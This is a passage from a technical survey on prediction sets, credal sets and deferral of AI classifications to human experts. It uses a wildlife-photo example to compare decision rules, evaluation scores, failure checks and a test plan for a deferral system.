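Hullman and colleagues raise the more basic objection that coverage does not determine what a decision maker should do. Suppose driving out to protect a flock costs a ranger 1, and leaving it unprotected costs 4 if the animal is a wolf. One photograph has probabilities of (0.52, 0.40, 0.08) for wolf, coyote and dog, and another has (0.12, 0.85, 0.03). If the conformal set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.10, both sets are "wolf or coyote". Yet the expected cost of leaving the flock unprotected is 2.08 for the first photograph and 0.48 for the second, so the ranger should drive out only for the first.

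Based on the probabilities, staying at home has an expected cost of 2.08 for the first photograph and 0.48 for the second, so the ranger should go out only in response to the first. The sets do not distinguish between the two photographs.

Hullman and colleagues describe a proof by Kiyani and colleagues that someone who wants to limit the worst loss should choose the action whose worst loss over the labels in the set is smallest. Under this rule, the ranger would drive out both times. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) derives the best rule for minimizing the expected loss under the worst distribution that the coverage guarantee allows, along with the best sets for that rule. These results answer the objection for cautious decision makers but not for those who want the lowest average loss.

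Probabilities have this advantage only if they are calibrated and the person using them has no relevant information that the model lacks. A biologist may have seen tracks that a coyote is three times as likely to leave as a wolf or a dog. If the tracks and the photograph are independent given the species, the probabilities at dusk change from (0.52, 0.40, 0.08) to (0.29, 0.67, 0.04), so "coyote" becomes a better answer than "wolf", which the model's original probabilities favour. But the biologist can at least combine those probabilities with the new evidence, whereas the set "wolf or coyote" gives no numbers to start from.

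The case for sets is partly practical. Hullman and colleagues note that the data needed to calibrate the probabilities of every class grow exponentially with the number of classes, while a conformal guarantee holds even for a poorly calibrated model. In one study they cite, clinicians said they would use sets to rule out conditions that make a treatment risky and to identify patients who should stay in hospital, neither of which requires picking one label.

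Their argument also counts against searching for the error rate that makes experts most accurate. Such a search treats people as a black box, and its result may not hold if the experts or the decision change. For example, the forced choice that suits the second biologist would make the first less accurate. The search also counts a missed wolf and a missed dog as equally serious, which the ranger would not.

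### Sets built around the expert's mistakes

Conformal prediction with the usual scores adds classes to the set in order of probability, regardless of which ones the expert confuses. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best set for the expert may omit the most probable class.

In their example, the classes are species, with probabilities of 0.40 for wolf, 0.35 for coyote and 0.25 for dog. The expert answers at random when the animal is a wolf, but recognises coyotes and dogs 60% of the time and calls the rest wolves. Choosing from all three species gives an accuracy of 0.49, and no conformal set does better. With the set "coyote or dog", the expert cannot answer "wolf" and is right whenever the animal is a coyote or a dog, so accuracy rises to 0.60.

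Finding the best set is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known that always works. De Toni and colleagues therefore use a greedy algorithm:

1. Rank the classes by probability.
2. Take only the most probable class, then the top two, the top three and so on.
3. Within each group, start with an empty set and keep adding the class that gives the highest predicted accuracy for the expert, until the set contains the whole group.
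4. Keep the best set found at any point.

Each group, once complete, is one of the sets a conformal method could produce. The greedy set therefore never has a lower predicted accuracy than the conformal one. The researchers tested both on the noisy images with a simulated expert based on real people's errors:

| Noise level | Expert alone | Classifier alone | Best conformal sets | Greedy sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
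| 80 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 95 | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| 110 | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| 125 | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

The greedy algorithm always did as well as checking every possible set. Its advantage over conformal sets was small here but larger on some synthetic data, where an expert who was right 38.2% of the time alone was right 78.2% of the time with the greedy sets and 73.4% with conformal sets. On the synthetic data, the greedy sets were larger on average but included both the true label and the label most commonly confused with it two to three times less often.

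These results are optimistic because the simulated expert followed exactly the choice model the algorithm used. Maximizing accuracy can also exclude a whole class. With the set "coyote or dog", the survey would never record a wolf from such photographs, although wolf is the most likely species. Survey teams should check accuracy for each species before using greedy sets with a forced choice.

### Letting the expert propose a set first

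In another approach, described in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), the human proposes a set of labels and the AI removes some or adds others. The final set may omit the true label in only a small share of the cases where the human included it, and must contain it in a chosen share of the cases where the human missed it.

The smallest sets that meet both limits come from applying two probability thresholds, one for keeping a proposed label and another for adding a new one. Suppose a volunteer proposes "coyote or dog" for the photograph at dusk. If the AI keeps proposed labels whose probability is at least 0.10 and adds others whose probability is at least 0.45, it removes dog and adds wolf, so the final set is "wolf or coyote".

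The method divides the calibration cases by whether the human's set contained the true label, then applies the conformal procedure to each group to calculate the thresholds. If later cases resemble the calibration cases, both limits hold on average. Another version adjusts the thresholds after each case, so it can adapt to changes in how people choose their sets.

Noorani and colleagues tested this on the noisy images and on synthetic patient records. They compared the final sets with conformal sets at about the same coverage. Each entry gives the coverage and the average set size:

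| | Human's set | AI alone | Joint set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, high noise, two labels proposed | 80%, 2.00 | 91%, 1.65 | 90%, 1.49 |
| Images, lower noise, one label proposed | 93%, 1.00 | 98%, 2.27 | 98%, 1.43 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-5, one label proposed | 71%, 1.00 | 91%, 1.76 | 91%, 1.59 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4o, one label proposed | 71%, 1.00 | 88%, 4.64 | 90%, 2.84 |

The joint sets were smaller than the AI's own sets in every case, and the human's proposal helped most where the AI's sets were long. But nobody proposed a set specifically for these tests. The researchers combined several people's labels for the images, which makes the "human" more like a panel, and used the output of a rule-based diagnostic program for the patients. They also measured only the sets, not whether a person would choose better from them.

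In a later experiment, people did make their own proposals. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, asked 50 people to count shapes in pictures shown for one second, over 1,000 trials in total. Each person gave a range of three numbers, saw the AI's set along with the picture again for half a second, and revised the range. The AI then gave another set and the person made a final choice.

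When the first range was right, the contents of the AI's set strongly affected people's answers. In one version of the system, people abandoned the right number in 35.3% of trials where the AI's set left it out, compared with 5.1% of other trials. In another version, people who had missed the right number found it in 35.8% of trials where the AI's set included it and 6.4% of trials where it did not.

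Part of these differences may arise because the AI fails on harder pictures. Random assignment to three versions of the system provides better evidence. People abandoned right answers more often when the system had a looser limit on harm, and they recovered from wrong answers more often when it had to supply more of the right answers they had missed. People were free to ignore the AI's sets, so letting them answer outside the set does not remove the harm.

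The method also lets users define harm. For example, a doctor might want the AI to protect any diagnosis they have proposed, or only one they have kept for two rounds. The guarantee on the long-run error rate holds regardless of how people behave, but it applies to the AI's sets and not to people's final answers.

### Showing an undominated set

None of these experiments used undominated classes, but several of the methods would work with them. Lowering the likelihood threshold α can only add classes, so the undominated sets for different values of α are nested, like conformal sets with different thresholds. The procedure of Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez could search for the α at which people are most accurate, under the same monotonicity assumption. Training a separate set of networks for each α might not produce exactly nested sets, so the designer should check this first.

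Whether to require a choice from the set can be decided under each distribution. This is the predicted accuracy of the two biologists for the photograph at dusk:

| | First network | Second network | Third network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First biologist, no list | 0.743 | 0.745 | 0.760 |
| First biologist, must choose wolf or coyote | 0.707 | 0.683 | 0.671 |
| Second biologist, no list | 0.860 | 0.843 | 0.845 |
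| Second biologist, must choose wolf or coyote | 0.899 | 0.870 | 0.852 |

The first biologist should be free to answer "dog" whichever network is right. The forced choice is better for the second biologist under every network, but its lead of 0.007 under the third network is too small to trust with only 20 past answers per species.

The same calculation can show when to shorten a set. Removing an undominated class makes sense if doing so improves the expert's predicted accuracy under every distribution, or if the class leads to the same action as one that remains. A rare class should stay if missing it would do serious harm. The expert should still be able to answer outside a shortened set, unless tests with similar experts show that forcing a choice from the set works better.

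Ordering the classes is harder. Putting wolf first because its average probability is higher suggests a ranking that the second network reverses. If the networks rank the classes differently, the display can list them in random order to avoid favouring one label, and state that the order has no meaning. If they rank them the same way, as with (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), the more probable class can come first.

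An expert could combine probability intervals with other evidence. For the photograph at dusk, the display could show "wolf 42–60%, coyote 30–50%". Tracks that favour coyote three to one would triple coyote's lowest value to 0.90, which is more than wolf's highest value of 0.60, so coyote would lead under every network. Tracks that favour coyote by only 1.5 to one would not be enough to decide between the two. Intervals therefore seem most useful to biologists who have other evidence, though whether people read them correctly needs testing.

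Some sets are better withheld from the expert. A list of nearly every species helps little, and a list for a photograph from an unfamiliar site may omit the right species. A set with a single undominated class should also be withheld if that class has only a narrow lead and the expert would have to choose from the set. In these cases, the survey could ask for an answer without showing a list.

It could also ask the volunteer for a list first and then combine it with the model's, as Noorani and colleagues do. Their guarantee holds for any score, so the thresholds could apply to each class's highest probability across the networks. A label the volunteer proposed would then be removed only if every network gave it a low probability.

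## Checking whether a deferral system works

After training a deferral system, a survey team needs to check whether it makes fewer serious mistakes than a simpler method. The best test data are held-out photographs that both the model and the biologist have labelled and whose species the team knows from physical evidence. The team can then calculate what the system would have done at any deferral rate.

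### Errors and costs at several deferral rates

Suppose there are 1,000 such photographs, an error costs 1 and the biologist charges 0.10 per photograph. The system defers the photographs the model is least sure about:

| Share deferred | Model's errors on the rest | Biologist's errors on deferred photographs | Total errors | Total cost | Errors with random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (model alone) | 150 | 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
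| 10% | 95 | 20 | 115 | 125 | 145 |
| 25% | 40 | 45 | 85 | 110 | 137.5 |
| 50% | 12 | 70 | 82 | 132 | 125 |
| 100% (biologist alone) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

Deferring half of the photographs gives the fewest errors, but deferring a quarter costs the least. The last column shows how much of the gain comes from choosing the right photographs. Deferring a random quarter would remove 12.5 errors, while deferring the least certain quarter removes 65.

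A deferral curve plots the error rate, or the accuracy, against the deferral rate. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* shows how to convert it into costs. If each deferral carries a fee of c, a point with deferral rate τ and error rate E has a cost of E + c · τ. Of the five rates in the table, 25% has the lowest cost for any fee between 0.012 and 0.20, and 10% has the lowest cost between 0.20 and 0.35. Above 0.35, the model should answer everything. Sending every photograph to the biologist is never the best choice, even when the fee is zero.

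### Scoring the whole curve

Researchers often reduce the curve to one number. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, define it for a small and a large model as

score = (area between the system's accuracy curve and random deferral) / (area between the ideal curve and random deferral).

Random deferral scores 0 and ideal deferral scores 1. Under ideal deferral, accuracy rises in a straight line with the deferral rate, from the small model's accuracy to the large model's. It reaches the large model's accuracy when the deferral rate equals the small model's error rate, then stays flat.

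For the survey, this curve would rise from 85% to 90% at a deferral rate of 15%. But the real system reaches 91.5% at a deferral rate of 25%. Joining the five points in the table with straight lines gives it a score of 1.43, better than the formula's "ideal". The formula assumes that the small model makes every mistake the large one makes. But a biologist gets some photographs wrong that the model gets right, so the two together can be more accurate than either alone.

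*Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence (2025)* avoids this problem by using as its bound the highest accuracy possible at each deferral rate, given both models' actual answers. This "oracle" first defers the cases that only the second model gets right, then those where the models agree, and finally those that only the first gets right. If the survey's model and biologist are both wrong about 30 photographs, the oracle reaches 97% accuracy by deferring 12%, and the system's score drops to 0.36. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences (2025)* instead reports the percentage reduction in the area under the loss curve compared with random deferral. Here the reduction would be 24%.

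The same system could therefore score 1.43, 0.36 or 24%. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* points out that such measures depend on how accurate the models are on the chosen dataset, so they are only useful for comparing deferral rules that use the same model, expert and cases. They also average over deferral rates the survey would never use. A worse model can score higher, as the tests of Gatekeeper showed.

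If the curve is far below the oracle's, the model's confidence may not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues measure this separation by the overlap between the distributions of confidence for right and wrong answers, where 0 means perfect separation and 1 means none. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) divides the gap to the ideal curve into five sources of error for models that abstain, and explains why calibration alone cannot correct a bad ranking.

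### Results by class and group

A system can make fewer errors in total and still do worse on one class. Suppose 150 of the photographs show coyotes and the model mislabels 40 of them. The system defers 60 coyotes, including 30 of those 40, to the volunteer who calls every coyote a dog. The number of mislabelled coyotes rises to 70, but the total number of errors would still fall if the system improved enough on wolves.

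The best deferral rate can also differ between types of case. Liu and colleagues varied the deferral rate in their cascade of models for detecting false statements. For three of the five types of error, accuracy peaked when the first model deferred 20% to 30% of items. For a fourth type, every deferral rate they tested lowered accuracy.

The team should compare both error rates and deferral rates between groups. Rabanser shows that someone could deny people service by manipulating a model's uncertainty while keeping its accuracy high. In a hospital, a model manipulated this way might defer one group of patients to a long queue without making more errors on them.

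Error rates estimated from small groups are uncertain. If a system mislabels 5 of 50 photographs of a rare species, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate on that species runs from about 3% to 22%.

### Scoring a set of classes

Deferral curves score final answers. To compare classifiers before any expert is involved, researchers also need a way to score predictions that name several classes, such as "wolf or coyote". The simplest is discounted accuracy, which gives a prediction of k classes 1/k points if it includes the true class and 0 otherwise.

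*Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2011) justifies this score with a betting argument. A bookmaker accepts bets only on single classes and pays 1 for a correct bet. A classifier that returns k classes can bet on one of them uniformly at random. If the set contains the true class, the bet wins with probability 1/k, whichever class is true. Uneven probabilities would do worse if the true class were the one least likely to be chosen, so 1/k is the highest expected payoff the classifier can guarantee.

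But they find the result unsatisfying. Suppose one physician always lists every possible disease, while another always names one disease, chosen at random. Both get the same discounted accuracy, although only the first is honest about not knowing. Zaffalon and colleagues therefore apply a concave utility function u to the score, which gives sets more than 1/k. If μ is a classifier's average discounted accuracy, its expected utility is approximately

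u(μ) + ½ · u″(μ) · variance.

The second derivative u″ is negative for someone averse to risk, so a more variable score has lower utility. With two diseases, the physician who lists both always scores 0.5, while the one who guesses scores 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so anyone averse to risk prefers the physician who lists both.

How much credit to give a prediction that contains several classes is a matter of preference. For two classes, Zaffalon and colleagues suggest a utility of 0.6 to 0.8 for leaving both open, and the choice can determine which classifier scores higher. They compared naive Bayes, which always gives one class, with its credal version on a dataset of 3,200 cases. On the cases the credal version left open, naive Bayes was right between 59% and 65% of the time, depending on the amount of training data. The credal version therefore did slightly better with a utility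 of 0.65, and naive Bayes would have done slightly better with 0.60.

How much a score should reward caution also depends on the number of decisions. A patient cares about one diagnosis, but over the thousands of photographs in a wildlife survey, good and bad luck largely cancel out. Zaffalon and colleagues show that, with a logarithmic utility, the advantage of listing every class over guessing shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows. A wildlife survey should therefore use a score close to discounted accuracy, while a hospital has more reason to reward caution.

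Another type of score rates the credal set itself. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) adds two penalties, the distance from the truth to the nearest distribution in the set and the set's width multiplied by a weight λ. A very wide set nearly always contains a distribution close to the truth, so a low λ rewards vague predictions. On CIFAR-10, with λ at 0.1, a network with 59% accuracy ranked above one with 93% accuracy. With λ at 1, the more accurate network ranked first of six and the other ranked last.

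None of these scores measures how well an expert chooses from the sets. Suppose two classifiers give identical answers on 700 photographs and return two species for each of the other 300. The first classifier's pairs include the true species 280 times and the second's 250 times, so the first scores better with any utility function. But if the first classifier's pairs are species that look alike, the biologist may choose correctly from only 60% of the pairs that include the true species, for 168 right answers. At 85% for the second classifier, the biologist would get about 212 right.

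### Coverage among deferred cases

Average coverage can also mislead, because the expert sees only some of the sets. Suppose conformal sets for 1,000 photographs have 90% coverage, so 900 contain the true species. The system accepts the 700 sets with a single label, of which 95%, or 665, are right. That leaves 235 correct sets among the 300 that go to the biologist:

(0.90 − 0.70 × 0.95) / 0.30 = 0.783.

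The biologist's sets contain the true species only about 78% of the time. If the biologist has to choose from them, 65 of the 300 answers will be wrong even if the biologist picks the true species whenever it is in the set. It would be false to tell the biologist that the sets are "90% reliable" for the photographs they see.

The team should therefore report coverage separately for deferred cases. To raise that coverage, it can fix the deferral rule and then calibrate a second threshold using only held-out photographs that the rule would defer. If new cases resemble the held-out ones, as is usually assumed, the sets shown to the biologist would then have 90% coverage on average, though they would be longer.

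Prediction sets can have high coverage and still include implausible labels. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* tested this on 438 images from cervical smears, each labelled by four experts as normal, low-grade, high-grade or an artefact. The researchers combined three networks with three conformal methods. With a coverage target of 95%, the sets contained the experts' majority label for 89% to 98% of images. The simplest method, which uses 1 minus the probability as its score, missed the target with all three networks.

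The sets matched the experts' labels much less well. Only about a third of the sets contained exactly the labels that the four experts had given for an image. At the 95% target, an average of 18% to 37% of the labels in a set were ones no expert had chosen, depending on the method and network. The sets also left out some labels experts had chosen.

An exact match is a harsh test, because conformal prediction is not designed to reproduce disagreement among experts, and a label that four experts reject could still be right. The experts themselves agreed only moderately, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

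### Failures and their signs

A system that passes these tests can still fail later. Some failures are visible in its routine records, but others require extra checks:

| Failure | Likely sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Sets widen as the ensemble grows | More deferrals without fewer errors | Rebuild the sets with 5, 10 and 20 networks on the same photographs |
| The model makes confident errors | None among deferred cases | Label a random sample of the photographs it kept |
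| New photographs differ from the old ones | A change in deferrals or species at one site, or no sign at all | Label a random sample from each site |
| The expert has too many cases | A backlog, hurried answers | Mix in photographs whose species is known |
| Experts change how they use the system | A change in how often they accept its labels | Track acceptance of right and wrong labels for each expert |

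The first failure follows from the definition of dominance, under which an extra network can add undominated classes but never remove any. When Manchingal and colleagues increased an ensemble from 5 to 30 networks, its credal sets grew, and any move closer to the truth was too small to make up for it. *Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data (2026)* compared the width of the credal set with an uncertainty measure based on averaging. With up to five networks, the width was the better guide to the true uncertainty in 34 or 35 of 40 test worlds. Neither was clearly better with 10 or 20 networks, and the averaging measure was better with 40. This may be because a few extreme networks determine the width of a large ensemble's credal set, but the researchers did not test this.

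Removing the most extreme networks is one remedy, but there is no agreed number to remove. In one experiment, Javanmardi and colleagues dropped the 8 of 20 networks furthest from the average to balance coverage against set size. Hofman and colleagues dropped none, because earlier work had found that this gave the best results. With the relative-likelihood method of Löhr and colleagues, the trade-off between coverage and set size changed little beyond about 20 networks. A survey team can choose how many networks to remove by comparing total costs on held-out photographs, and should repeat the comparison whenever it changes the ensemble.

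Wide sets do not reliably signal that the data have changed. The cervical study tested three networks on its own images with added noise and on pictures of bone marrow cells, which fit none of the four labels. In each test, the sets clearly grew for only one network, a different one each time. In earlier tests with gradually degrading images, a cascade even deferred less as its accuracy fell. A stable deferral rate therefore does not prove that a camera is still working well.

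Overload can make experts stop using a system. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of radiologists in which two of three departments left the AI's input out of their final judgements because they found it too demanding to evaluate.

### How abstaining changes the use of later advice

A system that sometimes withholds its advice may also change how people treat the advice it does give. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the responses of the 455 who passed checks on attention and understanding. Each person made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. For each decision, they picked an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their answer, but they never learned whether they were right.

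One group received advice from the AI on every decision. The other saw "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random from the third to the sixth. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option. Each decision had two good options, and the AI always recommended a good one that the person had not picked, so the advice was equally good in both groups.

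| | Advice every time | Advice withheld twice |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance, people who rated their financial skill highly (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Acceptance, everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental burden from 1 to 5, people who rated their skill highly | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Mental burden from 1 to 5, everyone else | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant, but the fall among people with lower ratings was not significant by itself. Weighted by group size, the gain and the fall almost exactly cancel out, so measuring only the average would have shown no effect. Wolczynski and colleagues recommend analysing the results of such tests separately by users' perceived expertise.

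Among people who rated themselves highly, withholding some advice seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance. For those whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the experiment when the AI gave advice every time, and rose from 60.6% to 67.2% when it withheld advice twice. The researchers attribute the effect to a lighter mental burden, but they estimate that this explains an increase of only about 2.3 percentage points.

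The experiment lasted about 15 minutes, and the "experts" were people who thought they were good with money, not professionals. The AI withheld advice at random, although participants had read that it would advise when its input was judged beneficial. Most importantly for deferral, the advice was never bad. If a real model's advice is sometimes wrong, biologists who accept more of it will also accept more mistakes. The survey team should separately measure how often biologists accept right and wrong labels, and should not assume that biologists will stay as accurate as before once the system selects which photographs come with advice.

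### A test plan

In a **silent trial**, the system runs on new photographs and records its answers and deferrals, but nobody sees them. The biologist labels every photograph as usual. A second expert or, where possible, a genetic test supplies the reference labels. The team can then draw the deferral curve, choose a threshold using some of the photographs and test it on the others. This trial cannot show how biologists will behave when they receive only the hard cases.

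Once the system is in use, experts audit it by labeling a random sample of the photographs it did not defer, without seeing the model's answers. As when collecting training labels, each audited photograph must be weighted by the number of photographs it represents. If an audit of 75 photographs finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 4%. With 300 photographs and no errors, that upper limit falls to about 1%. The team should decide in advance the error rate above which it will pause the system, and sample each site separately so that the overall average does not hide a failing camera.

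The team randomly assigns biologists to one of three groups: some work as before, some receive deferred photographs without the model's set, and some receive them with it. It should assign people rather than photographs, because advice on one photograph can change how a biologist treats the next. The main outcome is the total cost of errors, fees and delays across all photographs, including those the model answers itself. The team should also compare results by species, site and the biologists' self-rated experience.

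For such a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 8%, each group needs about 3,200 photographs with reference labels, if the errors are independent. But some biologists make more mistakes than others, so errors by the same person are correlated. If that correlation is 0.01 and each biologist labels 200 photographs, each group needs about 9,600 photographs. A small survey may be able to detect only large differences, and should then run its audits for longer.
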